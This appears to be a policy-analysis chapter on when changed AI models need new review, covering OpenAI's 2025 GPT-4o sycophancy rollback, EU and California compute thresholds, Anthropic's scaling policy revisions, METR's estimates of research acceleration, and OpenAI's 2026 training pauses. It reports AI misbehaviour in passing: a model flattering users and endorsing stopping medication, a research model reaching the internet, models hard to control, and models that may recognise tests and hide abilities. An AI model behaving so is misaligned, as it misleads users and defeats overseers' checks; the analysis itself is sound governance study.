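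On the whole, these figures support OpenAI's view that GPT-4.1 was not a new kind of danger, but developers had been building products on the model for a month before they saw the figures. OpenAI used the label "not a frontier model" to decide both how hard to look for catastrophic abilities and how much to tell the public. The label is a reasonable basis for the first decision but a poor one for the second, because developers who put a model in front of customers need to know how easily customers can mislead it, whether or not a more capable model exists.

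### How training taught GPT-4o to flatter

OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update twice. In its first, short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed the model's sycophancy on paying too much attention to short-term feedback. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside commentary, called that explanation "paper thin". On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer and much more informative account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

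OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each one, staff tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them. Much of the training was reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had also used for the original ChatGPT. The training scored each answer on a weighted mix of several reward signals, such as correctness, safety, and whether users liked it.

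The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also gave the model fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how a modest change in the weights can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while users give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90 per cent of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.63. At 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.64. The order reverses when the main signal's weight drops below about 71 per cent, and from then on every round of training pushes the model towards flattery. An engineer who lowered the weight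 from 90 to 80 per cent would have seen no reversal, and might have expected a further cut to 70 per cent to be just as harmless.

### The tests, the testers and the withdrawal

Before releasing the new version, OpenAI tested it on standard sets of questions about mathematics, coding and conversation, and the results were generally good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned people who deliberately seek harmful help, along with some sensitive subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it.

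None of these tests measured flattery. The A/B test was especially unlikely to reveal it because one of its measures of success was the thumbs-up button, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn approval.

Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this vague complaint against good measurements and decided to launch. It has since called that the wrong decision.

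The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and impulsive plans, and reinforced people's doubts. In one widely shared exchange, a user claimed to have stopped taking their medication, and the model said it was proud of them. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

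Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could correct the mistake within days. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and the company could not take back any advice they had received in the meantime.

### What OpenAI knew before the launch

The testers' unease was the only advance warning specific to this update. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Researchers at Anthropic had reported in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, so training on their preferences can encourage flattery. But the testers complained more about tone and style and did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its launch process.

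Only after the launch did OpenAI see how strong the effect was and work out that the combined changes had probably weakened the main reward signal. It also says the episode made it fully recognise how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

OpenAI wrote all this a week after the failure, when the testers' remark was bound to look more important than it had at the time. Its value as a warning depends on how often the testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well, which OpenAI has not published. Their unease deserved a lot of weight if they had complained about one major update in five, but hardly any if they had complained about all of them.

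Even so, the decision looks poor even without hindsight. Waiting another week would have done OpenAI little harm, since nobody urgently needed a new personality for ChatGPT. The staff who felt uneasy could have used that time to write a few hundred questions that invite flattery and compare the old version's answers with the new one's. Their unease was a weak sign, but it was worth following up because the check would have taken so little work.

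The update was incremental by Etzioni's definition, because it was one more step in a series whose direction nobody was reconsidering. It could do serious harm without being fundamental, like BP's plan for the Macondo well. The choice to reward the model for users' approval is more plausibly called fundamental. If nobody had complained, later updates would probably have built on that choice, and ChatGPT might have drifted towards saying whatever people enjoyed hearing.

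OpenAI's new rules let it block a launch over faults of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality. The company committed to acting on testers' impressions even when A/B tests look good. It also added tests for flattery, planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and promised to explain the known limitations of incremental updates as it does for major ones.

OpenAI said one lesson was that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". It now puts every update through a somewhat wider set of checks that take little work, and the people who run them have more power to stop a launch. This is more practical than taking the lesson literally and reviewing every update in full, which would leave OpenAI like the department with forty studies to do and enough analysts for three.

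### When the law treats a changed model as new

OpenAI wrote those rules for itself. The European Union and California have chosen different legal tests for when a changed model needs fresh outside scrutiny. Neither law's duties applied in April 2025, so applying either test to the GPT-4o update is hypothetical.

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) usually treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A provider must estimate the total before the main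 training run begins and, if it expects the total to exceed 10^25, notify the Commission within two weeks.

The Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after that main run as part of the same model's life. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, states that such work never creates a new model. OpenAI could therefore retrain GPT-4o every month, and change its character completely, without producing a new model in the Commission's sense. Whether GPT-4.1 counts as a new model depends on whether it had a large training run of its own, not on its new name.

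Under the EU's approach, the original developer must still keep its documentation up to date and continue assessing systemic risks, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before "key decisions" about the model. But the developer decides which decisions are key, and in April 2025 OpenAI would hardly have counted a fairly subtle personality update among them.

A different rule covers anyone else who modifies a model. They become the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The Commission uses this threshold as an indicator of its underlying criterion, a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission expects modifiers to reach the threshold only in exceptional circumstances. Even then, they have to document only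 the modification and the data used for it.

The EU's Code of Practice for these models comes closer to testing behaviour. Companies that sign it, as OpenAI did in 2025, agree to give the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each model with systemic risk. They must revise the report if further training materially changes what the model can do or tends to do in a way that undermines their case for its safety. When the change is deliberate, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

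The Code would fit the GPT-4o update best if flattery counted as a systemic risk, which is doubtful. Every signatory has to assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The update distorted many people's judgement, as manipulation does, but the Code is concerned with strategic attempts to do so, and this distortion was unintended.

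California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers developers' updates to their own models. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training by the developer. The law does not define "substantially modified", so each developer initially decides whether an update qualifies.

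The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Flattery, the worst fault of the April model, harms people in separate conversations, so a developer could publish a complete report on a similar model without mentioning it.

| Test | Does it cover the original developer? | The GPT-4o update | Not public |
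|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 operations | Yes | GPT-4o had probably passed it already, so the update changed nothing | GPT-4o's training computation |
| EU, one-third guideline | No | Would not apply to OpenAI | Computation used for the update |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it has signed | New assessment only if flattery counts as a systemic risk | Any such assessment of the update |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, above 10^26 operations | GPT-4o was probably too small | GPT-4o's training computation |

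The entries about GPT-4o's size rest on outside estimates, which put its training at a few times 10^25 operations. If those estimates are right, the model falls between the two laws' thresholds, and SB 53 would not have required a report on the update even if the law had been in force.

### Where these rules stand in December 2026

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents,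 as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office expects to use its formal powers when discussions with a company prove insufficient.

The one-third rule comes from guidelines that, unlike the Act itself, do not bind providers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has said it may revise the guidelines as the technology changes. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, including GPT-4o, have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

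SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ZwillGen. California's Department of Technology must begin reviewing the law's definitions, including its definition of a frontier model, by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

### A third of the original computation

Training computation is commonly approximated as six operations per parameter per token of text. Suppose a developer trained a model with 200 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens. By this approximation, the training took 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13), or 3 × 10^25 operations. Another company then trains the model further on a million conversations of 1,000 tokens each to give it a new personality.

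| | Tokens | Operations | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 25 trillion | 3 × 10^25 | 100% |
| One-third threshold | 8.3 trillion | 1 × 10^25 | 33.3% |
| New personality | 1 billion | 1.2 × 10^21 | 0.004% |

The company would have to do more than 8,000 times as much training to become the provider. Reinforcement learning uses more computation per conversation, because the model has to write its own answers before it can learn from them. Even if that multiplied the company's total by 100, it would reach only 0.4 per cent of the original training computation.

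The number of parameters appears in both calculations and cancels out. In effect, a company crosses the threshold if it trains the whole model on more than a third as much text as the model's maker did. The Commission chose a relative threshold so that people who modify small models would not face a heavier burden than those who modify large ones.

A modifier may not know how much computation the original model took, because developers often keep the figure secret. If it can't estimate the figure either, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. In the example, not knowing the figure would lower the threshold from 1 × 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, still far more than the new personality required.

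### Why computation is a convenient measure and a poor one

A developer can estimate how much computation training will take before it starts, either by multiplying parameters by tokens or by counting its chips and how long they will run. It has to plan and pay for the chips and their running time in advance, so the figure is already in its budget. The Commission allows an error margin of 30 per cent of the reported estimate, which matters only when a modification is close to the threshold of a third of the original model's computation. If the estimates for the original model and the modification are each off by 30 per cent in opposite directions, a modification that appears to use exactly a third of the original computation might use as little as 18 per cent or as much as 62 per cent.

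The amount of computation used in a first training run also helps predict a model's ability, as the scaling formulas for GPT-3 showed. Later training is different because it can redirect abilities the model already has. In 2019 OpenAI researchers were training a version of GPT-2 on human ratings when a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned overnight to write it. With the correct sign, the run would have used the same amount of computation to teach the model to avoid such text.

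OpenAI removed much of GPT-4o's flattery on that Sunday night by editing the system prompt, without any training. A similar edit could also make a model's behaviour worse, and neither edit would count towards a threshold for training computation.

The Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" and has looked into alternatives. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposed measuring how far a model's behaviour has changed. Its preferred method scores the old and new versions on a few broad abilities and adds up the differences. One advantage is that small changes in the same direction accumulate. If five updates each move a model by 2 points, a regulator who compares the latest version with the original sees a change of 10 points, rather than the 2 points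 between neighbouring versions. Etzioni wanted periodic broad surveys for much the same purpose.

But the preferred method would probably have missed the flattery. GPT-4o could still solve the same mathematics problems after the update, but its propensities, meaning what it tended to do with its abilities, had changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's propensities, and hence its risks, can change while its abilities stay the same, and they leave measuring propensities to later work.

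Pacchiardi and colleagues' other method compares the two versions' answers question by question and corrects for agreement by chance. If the versions agree on 90 per cent of the questions, and two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree on 70 per cent, the score is (0.9 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), or about 0.67. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. They think this method is too narrow for deciding whether a general-purpose model is new, because the result depends so much on the choice of questions.

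That weakness would be an advantage for someone checking an update. A set of questions about quarrels, illnesses and business plans would probably have shown that the April version answered very differently from the one before. The tester would have needed to know what people ask ChatGPT about, but not to suspect flattery in particular. She could have run the test only once the new version existed, however. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can set a limit in advance on how much a given amount of further training will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will arrive soon. A developer can therefore measure a change in behaviour before release, but before training it has little to go on besides the amount of computation.

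## Advance thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

A developer that can't predict how much further training will change a model can still decide in advance how to respond. It names a dangerous level of ability, tests new models for it, and promises stronger safeguards, or a halt, if a model reaches it. Training or releasing the next model is then a routine step until tests show that a model has reached that level. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies.

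### Testing at every fourfold increase

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on laboratory safety levels for handling dangerous germs. Models in 2023 were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it greatly increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities.

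The company had to test a model for these abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and every three months. Effective compute counts better methods as extra computation, so a technique that halves the computation needed for a given result doubles effective compute. GPT-3 took roughly a hundred times as much computation as GPT-2, so a developer going from one to the other would have had to stop and test three times, at 4, 16 and 64 times the starting point. According to the scaling formula for GPT-3, each fourfold increase cuts prediction error by about 7 per cent.

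The policy also required a safety buffer. The tests had to be strict enough that a model below the warning line would still not be dangerous after a sixfold increase. The next test was due after a fourfold increase, so no model could become dangerous between tests if Anthropic had set the buffer correctly.

This arrangement is a good practical answer to the regress charge. Computation is easy to measure, and Anthropic used it to decide when to run the expensive tests. The buffer was much harder to get right. Anthropic admitted in a review of its first year that it had not designed its tests in one field around the sixfold buffer, because it had no technique for predicting one confidently. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as letting it reason step by step, and a test that underrates a model can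 lead to a missed case. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk.

### Nine versions in under three years

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions, of which the last was the one Anthropic applied in November 2026.

| Version | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safety levels, fourfold trigger, sixfold buffer, promise to pause |
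| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI research, replaces fixed tests with a reasoned case, drops the buffer, and tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and splits the one for AI research in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | No longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Replaces the general promise to pause with company plans, industry recommendations and regular risk reports |
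| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for AI research and Anthropic's freedom to pause anyway |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the threshold for AI research and changes who sees the full risk reports |

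Anthropic had practical reasons for its 2024 changes. Its best tests were improving too quickly for the board to approve each one in advance, and a fixed list of tests might miss a new danger or raise an alarm too early. The three-month interval had forced staff to test often instead of thoroughly. Anthropic also decided that the early signs of model autonomy listed in the 2023 policy did not justify ASL-3 safeguards, and turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" that would only prompt further tests.

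Anthropic made some later changes at awkward times. It had originally promised to define the tests for each level before it built a model that belonged to the level below, but it dropped this promise in March 2025, seven weeks before it first applied ASL-3. Version 2.2 removed the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders, eight days before Anthropic had to meet that standard. Anthropic explained that the main danger came from large numbers of users tricking a model into helping with weapons, and much less from the few employees who might be able to steal it. That argument is sensible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

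### Claude Opus 4

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with ASL-2 safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or with ASL-3 safeguards if it had passed one. Claude Opus 4 did not clearly fit either description.

The threshold concerned helping people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic ran a small trial in which people spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25 per cent, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent. Anthropic did not think this large improvement proved that the model had crossed the threshold.

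Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule that out. Automatic filters checked conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic tightened security against theft of the model's weights. It also determined that Opus 4 did not need the next level of protection, and kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

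Advance sorting worked about as well as anyone could expect with Opus 4. Anthropic wrote down the criterion before it had the result, and it acted before anyone was hurt. It also rightly put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe, since a false alarm would mean extra expense and some refusals of harmless biology questions, while a missed case might help somebody build a weapon.

The decision was easier, though, because the safeguards were ready. If they had needed another year of work, the same uncertain evidence would have obliged Anthropic to hold back its best model for that year, and its staff would have had a strong reason to interpret the evidence differently.

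### The promise to stop

The next threshold, for AI that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, soon became hard to rule out too. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that judging this took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its evidence included a survey of its staff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of the argument in May (METR, 2026). It found the survey too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, some of it from METR's own tests.

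Two weeks after the February announcement, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The old version committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and states that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic presents this as a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. The argument is serious, and it predates 2026. Versions of the policy from October 2024 onwards already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. GovAI gives the change qualified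 support because it considers honesty about constraints better than a commitment the company won't keep.

A promise to stop only matters when a company would lose a lot by stopping, which is also when a competitor is likely to be close behind. A company that makes an exception for competition has therefore removed most of the cases in which the promise would have changed its behaviour.

Anthropic still commits to delaying development and release in two cases. It will delay if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that every such competitor can show its own risks are contained, until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good. Companies keep quiet about their unreleased models, so evidence of either kind may be rare. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free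 to pause in any other circumstances, but it does not commit Anthropic to do so.

### What counts as doubling

The policy now has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work if their aims were wrong. The fourth, on automated research, is the one Anthropic declared met in November 2026.

Anthropic's threshold can be met in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest sustained rate it had seen without such help. The second also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

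Progress compounds, so doubling its rate more than doubles the result. In the policy's example, computation and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years of progress in one would multiply effective compute by 9 × 9, or 81. If computation still only triples, methods must become 27 times as efficient. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that is three normal years of efficiency gains in one.

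Researchers would have to speed up even more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that the discovery of better methods depends about equally on researchers' labour and on computation for experiments:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiments)

Tripling the rate of discovery with the same number of experiments takes nine times as much labour. Easy improvements also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra roughly estimates that labour must become about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

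The word "doubling" in version 3.0 was ambiguous. Some readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which on Cotra's figures would happen long before the pace of progress doubled. Version 3.1 ruled that reading out. Version 3.4 excluded another case, in which AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress run out, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic argued that such a trend might simply continue, and that the threshold was meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. It admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". By July it had worded the same threshold in three ways in under five months.

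Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. If the doubled pace made effective compute grow 81-fold in a year, it would grow ninefold in six months, more than the old buffer was meant to cover. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a much more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Both commitments apply only after someone has noticed that the model is much more capable or poses greater risks.

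### METR's estimates

Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July 2026. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes a less confident sentence from the private version: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated that figures for one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

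A year earlier, a "plausible" case that Opus 4 had met a threshold was enough for Anthropic to bring in stronger safeguards. Under the 2026 wording, Anthropic has to determine that the threshold has been met. If it had applied the earlier standard to this threshold, it would probably have had to act in the summer.

METR published a second, broader study the same day. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining data on unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).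 METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't show whether the pace has doubled. If the error is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the true figure was at least 2. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

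METR had better evidence than these scores, but readers can't see most of it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, to withhold information that might help other developers go faster. That is a good reason for secrecy, since publishing the evidence could worsen the problem it describes, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement.

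They would have struggled to reach the same conclusion alone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. He also cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz was unsurprised and thinks others should have been too, but Greenblatt's forecast is evidence that this was not obvious to specialists beforehand.

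### Met by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and its prospectus had to describe the risks of the business. Zinner compares three versions. In the first, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amendment on 2 November, the company admitted that this had happened before and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study, concluded four days later that Anthropic had already crossed it.

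The second amendment, on 10 November, declared the threshold met based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what Anthropic had observed from current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card's conclusion covers only that model, while the amendment concerns the direction of the company's research.

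Counting expected progress directly answers the objection about hindsight. By the time test scores show that progress has doubled, the research behind them is months old and the next models are already in training, so a threshold based on scores will always trigger late. Anthropic had admitted to being late once, so it had reason to prefer a forecast.

But outsiders can't check the forecast. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not describe, and the filing does not specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. A company could use the same wording to declare a threshold met early, out of caution, or to keep expecting slightly less than a doubling and not declare it met. Publishing the forecasts about a year later would at least let outsiders check their accuracy.

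It is also unclear how much the declaration changed. Anthropic's planned responses include ambitious security research, recording all critical AI development so that other AI systems can search the records for problems, testing its models' aims more systematically, and outperforming outside bounty hunters at finding flaws in its safeguards. It had launched the security projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed one version of the last goal, for its filters against biological weapons, on 6 October, five weeks before the declaration. Preparing early is sensible, but it means that crossing the threshold prompted less new work than the term suggests.

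One duty does depend on the automated-research threshold. An outside reviewer must see the full version of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. Anthropic had not put Mythos 5.2 in that class, so this duty may not begin until the expected models exist. The company said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications".

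### OpenAI's thresholds and pauses

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI, and it names two levels of ability for each. A model with "High" ability could make existing routes to severe harm much easier and needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" ability could open up new routes and needs safeguards during development too. Like Anthropic, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protection. It also applied the framework more cautiously than the wording required. In July 2025 it used the safeguards for High biological ability on ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks by itself, without definite evidence that the model had reached that level.

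OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI describes the second pause and the rules it introduced afterwards in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

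The most interesting new rule for sorting decisions requires OpenAI to review a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI also writes safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The staged review needs no prior estimate of how capable a model is, because anyone can see when the model is about to reach the staff. Moves at these stages are considered important enough to review regardless of test results. This is practical for a company that makes only a few such moves a year, but OpenAI could not review every ChatGPT update this way.

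Neither review would necessarily have prevented the September incident, because the model involved was still at the research stage. The new limits on training therefore matter at least as much as the reviews.

### Models that stay inside the company

Release used to be the natural point for the most thorough review, because few people could use or misuse a model before then. It is a less natural point when the model helps to build its successors. METR guesses that most of the current acceleration at Anthropic came from AI, and the company's staff could have kept using that AI without releasing another model.

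*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

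Anthropic's answer seems right. Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from users who would misuse it, and a company can withdraw internal access more easily than it can recall published weights. But keeping it inside does little to prevent theft, sabotage by the model itself, or research that moves faster than anyone can supervise. It also hides the model from outside researchers and the public, who might otherwise notice a fault. For the threshold on automated research, the decision that sets a direction is probably the one to let a model work on its successors, which a company can make months before any release.

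Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy allowed this pause but contained no general rule requiring it. The threshold declaration twenty days earlier may have influenced the decision, but the company paused the releases at its own discretion.

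### Dangers without a threshold

A threshold covers only dangers that someone thought to include. The critic Zach Stein-Perlman objected in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that Anthropic's 2024 policy omitted models that scheme against their developers or copy themselves out of the company's control. The 2026 policy fills much of that gap with a threshold for sabotage. He also noted that cyberattacks were listed only for further investigation. They still have no threshold of their own in version 3.4, although Google restricted Gemini 4 Carbon because of its ability to find security flaws. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's framework included flattery, the flaw in OpenAI's most embarrassing update of 2025.

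How useful a threshold is depends on the tests used to check it. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its own hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described the same problem in a November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. A test that every new model passes can show that a model may have crossed a threshold, but not by how much.

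Past trends are little help if an ability arrives suddenly. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold for biological weapons, but he doubted that tests for such thresholds would catch a step change in advance. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale" and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The second possibility is more troubling, because a model that knows it is being tested could hide an ability or behave better than usual, a problem that does not arise when a nurse takes a pulse or a forecaster tracks a hurricane.

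The doubt applies most strongly to the old hope of calculating a buffer, and less to tests of a finished model. Even if an ability appears suddenly during training, a developer who tests for it before anyone uses the model can still find it in time. But research models begin to act during training and testing, which leaves developers very little time to find the ability first.

### Who may move the line

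At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI also wrote its own framework. Both companies can rewrite their own thresholds whenever a model comes close to them, but neither can loosen the computation thresholds set by law in Europe and California.

Anthropic and OpenAI have good reasons to revise their thresholds. Nobody in 2023 knew which tests would still be difficult in 2026, and a company that stuck to its first list would have spent much of its effort on the wrong dangers. The judges in the Kalkar case preferred a flexible standard to a fixed list of safety rules for the same reason. Anthropic (2026) defended the third version of its policy as a way to keep what had worked and to make its decisions more open. Some revisions made the policy stricter,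 for example by adding a threshold for state weapons programmes and giving the trust the power to demand an outside review. Anthropic also publishes each version with a list of changes, which makes much of this criticism possible.

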